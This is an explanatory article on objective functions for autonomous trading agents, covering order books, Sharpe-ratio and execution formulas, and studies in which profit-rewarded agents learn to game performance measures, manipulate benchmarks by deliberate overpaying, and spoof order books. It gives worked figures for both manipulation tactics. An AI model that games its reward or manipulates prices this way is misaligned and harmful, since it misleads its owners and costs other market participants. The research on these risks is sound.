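# Objectives and incentives for autonomous trading agents in financial markets

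## What trading agents do and who sets their goals

A trading agent is software that decides for itself which orders to send to a financial market, within limits set by its owner. These agents buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, the slides for a talk on beneficial AI, the computer scientist Michael Wellman (2016) wrote that algorithmic trading was already a major fraction of market activity by any measure.

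Every trading agent has a goal that somebody gave it, usually profit with some allowance for risk. This goal is called an objective function, a quantity that designers build or train the agent to maximize or minimize. Owners choose it to suit themselves, but the agent's orders help set prices that other people rely on. Much of the research on trading agents is about whether a privately chosen goal also serves those people.

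### How an order becomes a trade

Most large exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. A limit order names the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book until somebody agrees to that price. Suppose the book for one company's shares holds three offers to buy (bids) and three offers to sell:

| Shares wanted | Bid | Offer | Shares for sale |
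|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $9.99 | $10.01 | 200 |
| 300 | $9.98 | $10.02 | 300 |
| 500 | $9.97 | $10.03 | 400 |

Nothing trades yet, because the highest bid is two cents below the lowest offer. That gap is the spread, and its midpoint, $10.00, is a reasonable figure for "the price". A buyer now sends a market order for 500 shares, which trades immediately at the best available prices. The exchange matches it with the 200 shares at $10.01 and then with the 300 at $10.02. (If two sellers had been waiting at $10.01, the one who came first would have sold first.) The buyer pays $5,008, or $10.016 a share. The lowest remaining offer is $10.03, so the midpoint has risen to $10.01, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

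That one-cent rise is the order's market impact, the change in price that a trader's own orders cause. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. With ten times as many shares at every price, the same order would have filled entirely at $10.01 and left the midpoint unchanged.

Suppose also that the 200 shares at $10.01 came from a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the gap between the two prices, called the spread. This market maker started with no shares and had also posted the bid at $9.99. After the trade it owes 200 shares, so its inventory, the number of shares it holds or owes, is minus 200. If an ordinary seller then accepts the $9.99 bid, the inventory returns to zero and the market maker has earned $4. If good news arrives first and the shares jump to $10.10, buying them back costs $18 more than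 the market maker received. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Irene Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules turn orders into prices, describes Glosten and Milgrom's classic 1985 model of this problem, in which the spread compensates a market maker for sometimes trading with people who know more.

The buyer of the 500 shares may have been such a person, and had worked out that the company was worth $10.20 a share. If so, the purchase moved the price a little closer to the company's true value and raised price informativeness, which is how closely prices track what is known about an asset's value. But the buyer may equally have been a fund investing a customer's monthly deposit. Economists call such a participant a noise trader, because its orders carry no information about value. Either order would look the same in the book and move the price by a cent. In the other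 classic model that Aldridge describes, published by Kyle in 1985, an informed trader uses this resemblance to hide among the noise traders.

### The work, and how designers build software for it

Execution is the least controversial work trading agents do. A pension fund that wants 50,000 shares can't buy them with one order to the book above, which has only 900 for sale. An execution algorithm splits the purchase into small orders and spreads them over hours or days. A person has already decided what to buy, and the software chooses when, where and at what price. Buying quickly has more market impact, while buying slowly risks the price rising before the fund has finished.

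Machines now do almost all market making. According to Aldridge, high-frequency trading firms, which act within fractions of a second, had taken it over on most venues by the late 2000s. The early research that Aldridge reviews found that this narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. High-frequency traders amplified the fall as liquidity disappeared, though they did not start it.

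The rest is speculation, meaning trading on the firm's own judgement of where prices will go. Wellman's simplest example is an arbitrage agent, which watches several markets for the same asset and trades when the prices differ. Even here, somebody has to decide which assets count as the same. Jonathan Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech given as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, divides speculators by what they study. A value trader looks for information about the economy or a company that prices do not yet reflect. A flow-analysis trader studies supply and demand to work out who will have to buy or sell next. A value trader might buy a cheap share while a flow-analysis trader sells it, expecting a large holder to go on selling, and so pushes the price down further.

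Any of this work can run on fixed rules. A programmer might tell the system to buy 100 shares whenever the price drops two cents below its average for the past hour, and the system will do so even in conditions the programmer didn't foresee. When something goes wrong, an engineer can usually find the line of code responsible.

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software receives a numerical reward after each step, and actions followed by higher reward become more likely. To train a market maker this way, a designer might set the reward to the change each second in the combined value of its cash and inventory. The software then tries out quotes over many rounds in a simulated market. The designer specifies what counts as success but not how to achieve it, so the method commonly produces strategies that no one thought of.

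The newest kind of trading agent is the language-model agent, which is built on a large language model and given its goal in words. Its owner might write "grow this account steadily and avoid large losses", then connect the model to prices, news and a way to place orders. Aldridge counts these agents as the third wave of automation in markets, after the electronic order book and high-frequency trading. Such an instruction is easy to write, but it leaves the model to interpret "steadily" and "large".

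In practice firms mix these methods. Hall's understanding in 2024 was that firms used deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) to find trading signals, then put these into simpler and more predictable programs. In the speech, Hall also imagines a fuller version, a value-trading network called "Val". Val first learns from historical prices and economic data. Human evaluators then repeatedly choose between pairs of possible behaviours, and training adjusts the system towards their choices. Hall points out that evaluators use this technique because a good reward function is hard to write, but Val ends up with a reward function that nobody knows.

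### Goals in layers

Several people shape a trading agent's goal, often by replacing what matters with something they can measure sooner. For example, a teacher paying into a pension wants a decent income in thirty years' time. Nobody can measure that now, so the pension fund hires an investment firm and judges it by its yearly return against a share index. The firm cannot run its dealing desk on a yearly figure, so it judges the desk by the cost of its trades, perhaps by comparing the price paid with the average price of all trades in that share on the day. The desk then sets its execution algorithm to minimise the cost measured this way.

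The replacements are sensible, but an algorithm can score better on one without getting the fund a better price. Suppose the share price was $10.00 when the manager decided to buy. The algorithm pushes the price up and pays $10.40 on average, while everyone else that day pays $10.20. If the fund's purchases make up half the day's trading, the market average is $10.30 and the algorithm has missed it by ten cents. If they make up nine-tenths, the average is $10.38 and the miss is two cents. The teacher's pension has paid 40 cents a share over the starting price in both cases. The second score is better only because the fund's own purchases make up most of the average.

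According to Hall, whatever measure a reward function specifies becomes the target, so if that measure is only a proxy, a system that starts out aligned with its owner's purpose may drift away from it. A human dealer might notice that the score no longer measured anything useful and tell the manager, but software that optimises the score has no incentive to do so unless someone has made that part of its task.

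### Private return and public function

The market is, in a sense, one more layer above the teacher, and nobody manages it. Hall describes a financial market as an information-processing system that takes in news and analysis and produces tradeable prices. People use those prices to pass on risks they do not want to carry, and companies and households use them to judge what things are worth. For both purposes, the public needs fair prices, meaning prices that reflect all available information, and a market that absorbs shocks instead of amplifying them. Traders seek return, and hardly anyone in the chain from investor to algorithm earns anything for providing fair prices or a stable market.

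The traditional view, based on the efficient market hypothesis, is that markets produce roughly fair prices without anyone aiming for them, because traders who care only about their own returns correct each other's errors. A well-known 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, described by Aldridge, gives this some support. They filled a market with programs that bid at random, and it allocated goods almost as efficiently as a market of people, but only when a rule prevented the programs from making trades at a loss. Aldridge concludes that a market's efficiency depends mostly on its structure and little on how sophisticated its traders are.

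That result is real, but it applies only partly to trained agents, which, unlike random bidders, will try to cause and profit from other traders' mistakes if doing so increases their reward. Hall's flow-analysis trader already shows that seeking private return can diverge from finding the fair price, even without deception. In the speech, Hall also raises two larger worries about neural networks that choose and execute their own trades. They might make markets more efficient in good times but brittle and closely correlated, and their incentives might diverge from the public good, so that some learn behaviour that amplifies shocks. Hall called this an extended thought experiment about future systems and said it did not describe anything visible in the market of 2024.

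Human traders also pursue returns, but Wellman argued in 2016 that software is faster and more precise, applies programmed or learned models to circumstances no one anticipated, and makes it easy to copy one method across exchanges worldwide. The slides then describe an arbitrage agent at four increasing levels of aggressiveness. At the first, it passively searches for price differences. At the second, it tries to enlarge them by provoking market movements, for instance through spoofing, which is misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. At the third, it creates new opportunities by inventing financial instruments or deliberately fragmenting markets, and at the fourth, it maliciously subverts markets. The agent has the same instruction at every level, to profit from price differences, and only its competence and its limits determine how far it goes.

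This is why Wellman proposed finance as a proving ground for making autonomous agents beneficial in general. The stakes are high, automation arrived early, agents interact faster than people can follow, and the difficulties are as much legal and economic as technical. As agents become able to do more on their own initiative, someone has to decide which actions are permissible and be able to enforce that decision, a problem that arises earlier in trading than in most fields.

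### How far adoption has gone

The best recent figures on newer kinds of agent come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK finance, published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied and 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, where a human must approve certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. The categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

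These figures cover the whole financial services industry, including insurers, and the most common agents were for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of respondents expected to use agents for sensitive activities, such as executing trades or initiating payments, within the coming year. But the survey covered only AI agents, so the 2% may well exclude a conventional market-making program that has run unattended since 2009. The figures therefore don't show that humans approve nearly every trade.

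Human traders said in November that agentic traders were "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their employers' policies are consistent with that view. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix that draws on Financial Times reporting. Banks do use language models to help build the bots that answer clients' requests for currency quotes, according to Parsons's *Next-gen FX* (2026).

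Cryptocurrency markets may adopt trading agents sooner. Bots already trade on crypto exchanges, and in *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics company Nansen, predicts that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. His company is in the crypto business, which is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of his forecast.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, noted that recent incidents showed how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee still regards their use in systemically important functions as limited. The committee warned, however, that many agents responding to similar information could strain markets even if each one operated as its owner intended.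 Because so few of these agents trade freely, the Bank is studying them in simulated markets. Its Project Logos, run with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, has AI agents act as portfolio managers.

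## How a trading goal is written as a formula

The designer of a trading agent has to write down what counts as profit and how much risk is acceptable. These instructions may be a sentence or two for a language-model agent, but for most other agents they are a formula that turns a record of trades into one number. Small changes to the formula can produce very different trading.

### Profit, with and without risk

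The simplest objective is profit alone. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, a 1998 paper, write it for an agent that trades one asset and holds one of three positions: long (+1), which gains when the price rises, short (−1), which gains when it falls, or neutral (0). Leaving out the interest on cash, the agent's profit is

total over all periods of: position × price change − δ × size of any change in position

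where δ is the cost of trading one share. If the agent expects a three-cent rise but pays two cents to buy and two more to sell, it stays out.

This formula does not account for risk. A bet with a 51% chance of winning $1 million and a 49% chance of losing $1 million has an average profit of $20,000, so the agent prefers it to a certain $19,000. Whenever the agent expects a gain after costs, it takes the largest position its owner allows, so the owner's position limit is the only control on risk. If the owner also includes outside holdings in the total, and their value depends on the same price, the agent has a reason to move that price.

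The usual remedy is to subtract a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance of profit from its own average:

expected profit − λ × variance of profit

The number λ (lambda) measures how much the owner dislikes risk. Suppose an agent expects to gain two cents a share over the next period, and the standard deviation of the price change (σ) is 50 cents. The best holding is then 0.02/(2λσ²). With λ at 0.000004 this comes to 10,000 shares, and doubling λ halves it. If σ doubles to $1, the best holding drops to 2,500 shares because the formula squares σ, so the agent sells three-quarters of its shares even though its forecast hasn't changed. Many agents with this objective would sell at the same time. Designers can also subtract other terms from the objective, including penalties for breaking rules.

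### A risk-adjusted reward for every step

Fund managers more often use the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A fund that beats the interest rate by 6% a year, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a ratio of 0.5. Borrowing to double every position doubles both figures and leaves the ratio unchanged. Maximising the ratio therefore favours steady profits but doesn't determine how much money the agent should invest, so someone else must decide that.

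The ratio describes a whole period, whereas a reinforcement learner needs a reward after each step. For this purpose Moody and Saffell use the differential Sharpe ratio, which they had recently devised with colleagues. It measures how far the newest return moves a running version of the ratio. If R is the newest return, A the running average of earlier returns and B the running average of their squares, the reward is

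[B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

For example, an agent that has averaged 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 1% has, in percentage units, an A of 0.5, a B of 1.25 and a denominator of 1. Its reward is 0.69 for a month at +1% and −1.81 for a month at −1%. The reward peaks at 1.25 for a return of 2.5% and falls for higher returns. A month at +5% gets −0.31, the same as a month with no return, and a month at +6% gets the same reward as a loss of 1%. The Sharpe ratio counts exceptional gains as variability, so this reward can train an agent to avoid them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) also tests a version that counts only losses as risk, which removes the penalty for large gains.

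Moody and Saffell used the reward to train agents to trade the S&P 500 share index against US Treasury bills once a month. Each year from 1970 to 1994, they retrained the agents on the previous 20 years and tested them on the year ahead, with trading costs of 0.5%. Following the agents' majority vote achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, against 0.34 for holding the index. A version based on Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, traded more often and reached 0.63. These are good results, but they cover 300 monthly decisions in one market, and much of the advantage came from avoiding a few large falls, such as those of 1974 and 1987.

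*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) still uses this reward, with running averages that look back over roughly one trading year. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a method for training on the exact Sharpe ratio. This method clearly beat the step-by-step approximation in the years used for training, but the agent still over-fitted, meaning that it learned chance patterns in past prices that did not recur. A more exact objective does not prevent over-fitting and may even help the agent find more of these patterns.

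### Selling 90,000 shares

An execution agent's objective covers only the cost and risk of completing the trade. In *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, Almgren and Chriss (1999) have the agent minimise expected cost plus λ times the variance of cost. They measure cost against the price before selling began, which avoids the pension fund's problem with the day's average price.

Consider an agent that must sell X = 90,000 shares in two periods. It sells n₁ shares in the first and the rest in the second. Selling n shares in one period lowers the average price received by η × n, so the market impact costs η × n² in total. Any shares left after the first period are exposed to one random price move with standard deviation σ. The agent minimises

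η·n₁² + η·(X − n₁)² + λσ²·(X − n₁)²

The first two terms are the impact costs of the two sales, and the third is the charge for risk. At the minimum, moving one more share into the first sale neither raises nor lowers the total, which means that

2η·n₁ = 2(η + λσ²)·(X − n₁)

and therefore

n₁ = X(η + λσ²)/(2η + λσ²)

Suppose σ is 50 cents and η is $0.000001, which means that selling 10,000 shares at once lowers their average price by one cent.

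| Weight on risk | First sale | Second sale | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 45,000 | 45,000 | $4,050 | $22,500 |
| λσ² = η | 60,000 | 30,000 | $4,500 | $15,000 |
| λσ² = 2η | 67,500 | 22,500 | $5,063 | $11,250 |

Only λ differs between the rows, yet this changes the agent's plan from selling the shares in equal halves to selling three-quarters of them at once. Market data alone cannot determine the right value of λ because, as Almgren and Chriss acknowledge, it depends partly on the trader's tolerance for risk.

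There are two reasons not to set λ to zero. First, starting from two equal sales, moving 1,000 shares into the first sale raises the expected cost by $2 and lowers the standard deviation by $500, a trade-off few owners would refuse. Second, at λ = 0 the impact cost η cancels out, so the agent sells a thinly traded share on the same schedule as a heavily traded one. A negative λ, which would suit an owner who likes risk, makes the agent put off selling. If λσ² is −η/2, it sells only 30,000 shares in the first period.

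With many periods, a risk-averse agent similarly sells quickly at first and more slowly later. Its pace depends on volatility, impact and λ, and given enough time it sells most of the order well before the deadline. The size of the order does not affect the fraction sold in each period, which is hard to believe for a very large order. Almgren and Chriss attribute this to their assumption that impact per share grows linearly with the size of the sale, and they suggest using a higher η for larger orders.

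### Quoting prices with an inventory

A market maker's problem is to earn the spread without accumulating a large inventory. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, give it an objective that, for small risks, amounts to expected final wealth minus γ/2 times its variance. The number γ (gamma) does the same job as λ. From this they derive the price at which the market maker would be indifferent between trading and doing nothing:

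indifference price = s − q·γσ²·(T − t)

Here s is the midpoint of the market, q is the inventory and T − t is the time left until the end of trading. The agent centres its quotes on this price and sets the gap between them at

γσ²·(T − t) + (2/γ)·ln(1 + γ/k)

where k describes how quickly customers disappear as the quotes move away from the midpoint.

With the values that Avellaneda and Stoikov simulate (s = $100, σ = $2, γ = 0.1, k = 1.5 and one unit of time left), a market maker with no inventory bids $99.15 and offers at $100.85. If it then buys two shares, the indifference price drops by 80 cents, and it bids $98.35 and offers at $100.05. Sellers now find its bid unattractive and buyers find its offer cheap, so the inventory tends to shrink. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of three values of γ and compared the result with a market maker that quoted the same average spread but ignored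 its inventory:

| γ | Average spread | Profit | Standard deviation of profit | Profit when ignoring inventory | Standard deviation when ignoring inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1.35 | 68.6 | 8.7 | 68.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.1 | $1.49 | 65.0 | 6.6 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
| 1 | $3.02 | 31.4 | 5.0 | 44.0 | 11.0 |

Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the owner's profit by about 5% and its variation by about a quarter. Raising it again to 1 removes about another quarter of the variation, but also more than half of the remaining profit. It also doubles the spread, so customers pay more to trade. These figures come from a simulation in which prices move purely at random and no customer knows more than the market maker, so they leave out the danger of trading with better-informed customers.

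Designers of learning agents use a simpler version. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025), the reward at each step is the change in profit minus a multiple of the squared inventory, with an extra penalty for inventory left at the end. The researchers also trained a market maker whose only goal was to reduce a rival's reward. In their synthetic market, it took a large share of the orders and narrowed the average spread. The narrower spread was good for customers, but the market also became more concentrated, and the benefit may not last once one firm has most of the business.

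### Good scores for bad trading

These formulas are proxies too, and the Sharpe ratio is the best-studied example of how a proxy fails. Its weakness involves put options, which give the buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. Somebody who sells puts on a share index, with the fixed price far below the index's current level, collects a small fee in most months and pays out heavily in a crash. This is a form of insurance and requires no forecasting skill.

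A strategy of this sort might gain 1% in 49 months out of 50, on average, and lose 49% in the other. Its average return is zero, but it has a 48% chance of getting through its first three years without a loss. Its record would then be 36 identical gains, and because they don't vary, the Sharpe ratio would have no upper limit.

The Sharpe ratio can understate genuine skill. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) used US share prices from 1981 to 1999 to calculate the results of an imaginary analyst who always knew which half of the companies in each industry would do better over the coming year. Such an analyst never has a losing year, but spreading money equally over all the industries gave a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26 because the size of the gains varied from year to year.

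A long record makes the trick harder but does not prevent it. Goetzmann and colleagues show that an unskilled manager can raise even the true ratio, the one an endless record would reveal. The best fixed strategy sells both puts and calls, where a call gives its buyer the right to purchase at a fixed price. The manager gives up the largest gains, which the ratio counts as risk anyway, and takes on rare large losses in return for a steady income. A manager who can adjust the strategy along the way raises the ratio most by taking bigger positions after poor results, although most clients would strongly object to that.

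They connect this with Integral, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. The fund appears to have sold puts on US share indexes as part of its method. According to press reports they cite, the manager told clients that the fund could lose money only if the shares fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million.

A human manager may do this knowingly, but a learning agent could arrive at the same strategy without any intent to deceive. If its training data contain no crash, selling crash insurance earns a high and steady reward. The differential Sharpe ratio also encourages this strategy, because it lowers the reward for exceptional gains. Counting only losses as risk doesn't help, because the strategy has no losses before the crash.

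The same four economists later looked for a measure without this defect. *Portfolio performance manipulation and manipulation-proof performance measures* (Ingersoll, Spiegel and colleagues, 2007) found that gaming substantially affects popular measures even when trading is expensive, but that a manipulation-proof measure exists under certain conditions. It resembles an average of scores that fall by more with each further dollar lost. One such score for a month is −1/(1 + r)², where r is the month's return. Cash that earns nothing scores −1. In the insurance example, a month with a 1% gain scores −0.98 and the crash scores −3.84, so the long-run average is −1.04 and the strategy ranks below cash.

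Before the crash, the average is still −0.98. No measure can detect a loss that has not happened, but under this one the lucky record scores no higher than a dependable 1% a month would deserve, while under the Sharpe ratio its score has no limit.

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers with no special ability can game any pay scheme intended to reward superior results, and can take a sizeable part of the fees meant for skilled managers. They can do so even if clients postpone pay, reclaim bonuses or penalize poor results. Managers often choose a trading agent's objective, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's Sharpe ratio has little reason to give the agent a better measure to optimize.

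### Costs that the agent never sees

Selling insurance causes trouble partly because the fee arrives now and the loss arrives later. A horizon that is too short causes the same problem in ordinary trading. Suppose the agent with 90,000 shares is scored only on the first period, and λ is zero. It then scores best by selling nothing in that period and leaving all 90,000 shares for the second, where selling them costs $8,100, twice the minimum. If the second period instead counts half as much as the first, the agent sells 30,000 shares in the first period and leaves 60,000 for the second, for a true cost of $4,500. Reinforcement learning commonly discounts later rewards in this way, so the discount rate is part of the goal even when the designer thinks of it as a technical setting.

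The market-making formula has a similar flaw. Its inventory adjustment shrinks to zero as the end of trading approaches, because Avellaneda and Stoikov value leftover shares at the midpoint price, as if the owner could sell them all there at no cost. One fix is the extra charge that Wang and colleagues put on final inventory.

The training simulator can also omit costs. If it charges a flat fee per share and leaves out market impact, splitting an order saves no money. With any positive λ, the agent then learns to sell all 90,000 shares at once to avoid the risk of waiting. That is the correct choice in the simulator, but it costs $8,100 in the example's market.

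In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) measured how much the choice of cost model affects trading agents. They trained agents to trade Nasdaq 100 stocks, once with a flat 0.1% fee and once with a market impact model, based on Almgren and Chriss, in which costs grow with order size. Under the flat fee, one agent with default settings spent $200,000 a day on trading and replaced 19% of its portfolio daily. Under the impact model, it spent $8,000 a day and replaced 1%. Its total return in the test period fell from 22% to 18%, but it took less risk, so its Sharpe ratio rose slightly.

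The flat fee also changed which learning algorithm looked best. After tuning, one algorithm returned 34% under the flat fee and 25% under the impact model, while another went from 24% to 30%. A firm that relied on the flat-fee simulator would have picked the algorithm that did worse under more realistic costs. Each return reflects only the costs in its own simulator, so the 34% is partly due to the flat fee leaving out market impact. When Abbade and Costa let agents borrow and sell short, one algorithm improved greatly under the impact model and another got worse.

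*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested trading agents built on language models. Only 47 reported explicit transaction costs, so the profits reported in the other 33 deserve little weight.

### Three agents that differ in their reward

If the objective matters this much, agents that differ only in their reward should trade differently. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, a pilot study published in October. Their agents traded one cryptocurrency at a time, and each hour could move one step between holding nothing, being half invested and being fully invested. All of them started with the same reward, which was the next hour's return on the position minus trading costs, divided by recent volatility, with a penalty for being invested during a crash. The researchers then changed this reward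 in three ways.

| Agent | Change to the reward | Signals it relied on most, apart from time of day |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrageur | Extra penalties for volatility and for frequent trading | Fall from the week's high; returns of the other two currencies |
| Manipulator | Bonus for every change of position; short horizon | Short-term volatility; current position |
| Herd-follower | Bonus for being invested after prices rise and out after they fall | Price trend over the last 24 hours and the last 4 |

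The data were hourly prices of AAVE, Ethereum Classic and SUI from March 2024 to February 2026, and the charted test results cover about 1,750 hours, or ten weeks. The researchers defined an hour of stress as one in which the strategy lost more than 2% after costs. They counted such hours in a rolling 24-hour window and judged from charts how long each run lasted.

Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest episodes of stress, while manipulators had the fewest and longest. Arbitrageurs had the steadiest Sharpe ratios where they traded, and also the highest volatility. On two of the three currencies, one version of the arbitrageur avoided penalties for volatility and trading by holding nothing. Aldridge and colleagues rightly decline to call this rational behaviour. It is a well-known risk of adding penalties to a reward, because an agent may avoid them all by doing nothing.

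The results show that changing the reward changes how the agents trade, but they can't establish much about what these agents would do to a market, because each agent trained alone on recorded prices that its orders could not move. The "manipulator" was therefore only an agent with a bonus for trading often. Its long spells of stress were most visible in one stretch of about 50 hours, so a single crash may explain them. The paper also says in one place that it averaged results over five training runs, and in another that it used a single run per configuration. If there was only one run, some of the differences may be due to chance.

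A companion paper, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), works out mathematically what such rewards would do if trades did move prices. In its basic model, the price change in each period is random news plus a push from the agents. Herd-followers push in the direction of the last move, and contrarians push against it. If the push is as large as the standard deviation of the news, the chance that a fall is followed by another fall is 84% in a market of herd-followers and 16% in a market of contrarians. If every falling period counts as stress, episodes last 6.3 periods on average with herd-followers and 1.2 with contrarians. Volatility and the number of falling periods are identical in both markets, so a supervisor watching only those figures could not tell them apart.

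In the pilot, the herd-follower's stress was brief because it sells after a fall, but those sales prolong the fall for everyone else. Aldridge proves that if the herd-follower responds only to the last move and changes its position in half steps, its own stress cannot last more than two periods.

An agent that simply seeks profit would not necessarily steady the market either. In the model, which has no outside price to trade against, betting against the herd always loses money, and joining it makes money if enough others do too. When 15% of the profit-seeking agents started out joining the herd, learning reduced that share to about 1%. When 40% did, the share rose to 98%, and runs of falling prices lengthened from 2.6 periods to 3.6. Market makers could shorten these runs to 2.0 periods by taking the other side.

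The assumption about outside prices matters a lot here, because many cryptocurrencies trade on several exchanges at once and arbitrage between them could supply the missing opposition. The pilot's data do not yet directly support the model. Over the full two years, hourly returns in the three currencies showed no statistically significant tendency to continue or to reverse. Bad hours clustered, but Aldridge attributes this to volatility that changes over time, which the model leaves out.

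## How a profit goal leads an agent to manipulate prices

An agent rewarded only for profit may learn to manipulate prices without being told to, because profits from manipulation raise its reward like any others. In a market that responds to its orders, the agent may find that some orders raise its reward only because they change a price or mislead other traders. Placing orders for that purpose is manipulation. An agent cannot learn to move prices while it trains on recorded ones, because its orders do not affect them.

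### Paying too much on purpose

The simplest case is manipulating a benchmark, a published figure that summarises market prices, such as a share index or the day's exchange rate. Many contracts pay out according to a benchmark, so a trader who holds them can gain by moving it. People did this long before software could. For example, US and UK regulators fined six banks more than $5 billion for manipulating exchange rates, as Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019) recount in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*.

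Suppose an agent holds a contract worth 10,000 times a benchmark, the average price of all the shares traded in a certain hour. The shares are worth $10.00, and other people trade 4,000 of them at that price. The agent buys 1,000 at $10.50. It has overpaid by $0.50 a share, or $500, but the average price of all 5,000 shares is now $10.10. The contract gains 10,000 × $0.10 = $1,000, so the agent is $500 better off.

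More generally, if V shares trade in the hour, overpaying by a total of c dollars raises the average price by c/V. A contract that pays C times the benchmark then gains C × c/V, which is more than c if C is larger than V. In this simple market, manipulation is therefore profitable if the contract covers more shares than are traded while the benchmark is being set. That condition is easy to meet, because the volume of contracts settled on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades used to calculate it (Zhang, 2019).

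If the owner leaves the contract out of the agent's reward, the same purchase scores −$500 and the agent has no reason to make it. If the contract gained value when the benchmark fell, the agent would sell too cheaply instead.

Shearer and colleagues studied this motive in a simulated limit order book market for one asset, whose true value fluctuates around 100,000. Ten background traders and one manipulator trade in sessions of 10,000 steps. Each trader arrives about once every 200 steps, receives an imprecise estimate of the asset's value, withdraws any old order and offers to buy or sell one unit. The background traders choose at random how much profit to ask for, much like the random bidders in Gode and Sunder's experiment, and have no stake in the benchmark. The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the session, which the researchers chose because earlier theoretical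 work had found this kind of average fairly robust.

The manipulator's objective is

trading profit + contract holding × benchmark

where the holding is either 40 or −40. In the 2019 experiment the researchers wrote its strategy by hand. It worked out a price as a background trader would, then shifted that price in the direction that helped its contracts. They offered it five sizes of shift, from zero to 5,000, and looked for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no trader gains by switching to another. In every market they tried, they found one in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500, or 2.5% of the asset's usual value. It lost money on its trades and more than recovered it on its contracts.

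*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) later replaced the fixed rule with an agent that generated strategies through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the orders. As with the fixed rule, the manipulator did worse in the market and gained more through the benchmark.

The manipulator's trading losses went to the background traders, who ended up better off and so had no reason to avoid the manipulator or complain about it. Whoever held the other side of the contracts lost money, but in the model those people weren't in the market. The combined gains from trading also fell, because the manipulator's prices drew people into trades that otherwise wouldn't have been worth making.

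These experiments show that a combined reward can make an agent deliberately trade at a loss. They provide much less evidence about how often the manipulation would succeed in practice, because the market had only eleven traders, none of whom suspected manipulation, and real benchmarks often use more complicated calculations.

### Misleading traders who read the order book

Manipulating a benchmark requires real trades at bad prices. Spoofing is cheaper because the misleading orders never have to trade. A spoofer who wants to sell at a higher price places large buy orders, waits for other traders to take them as a sign of demand, sells, and then cancels the buy orders. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao, alleging that he used a program to place about $200 million of sell orders and that the program replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling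 them.

Wang and Wellman (2017) reproduced the tactic in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, using a market much like the one in the benchmark experiments, with either 28 or 65 background traders. These traders could choose between two kinds of strategy. One kind ignored the order book and relied on the trader's own estimate of the asset's value. The other kind also learned from the book, by using recent orders to estimate how likely an offer at each price was to trade. It then chose the price with the highest expected gain:

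(gain if the order trades) × (estimated chance that it trades)

Suppose a buyer who thinks a share is worth $10.12 considers two bids. A bid of $10.00 would gain 12 cents and seems to have a 70% chance of trading, so its expected gain is 8.4 cents. A bid of $10.04 would gain 8 cents and seems to have a 90% chance of trading. Its expected gain is 7.2 cents, so the buyer bids $10.00.

Now a spoofer places a huge order to buy at $10.01. The order does not trade, and the learning buyer counts it as evidence that a bid of $10.00 would fail too. If the buyer's estimate of the chance that a $10.00 bid will trade falls to 50%, the bid's expected gain drops to 6 cents, and the buyer bids $10.04 instead. Sellers who learn from the order book take the same order as a sign that they can easily get $10.01, so they ask for more, and prices rise. Spoofing only works if some traders learn from the book,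 since a trader who ignored it would not have changed its bid.

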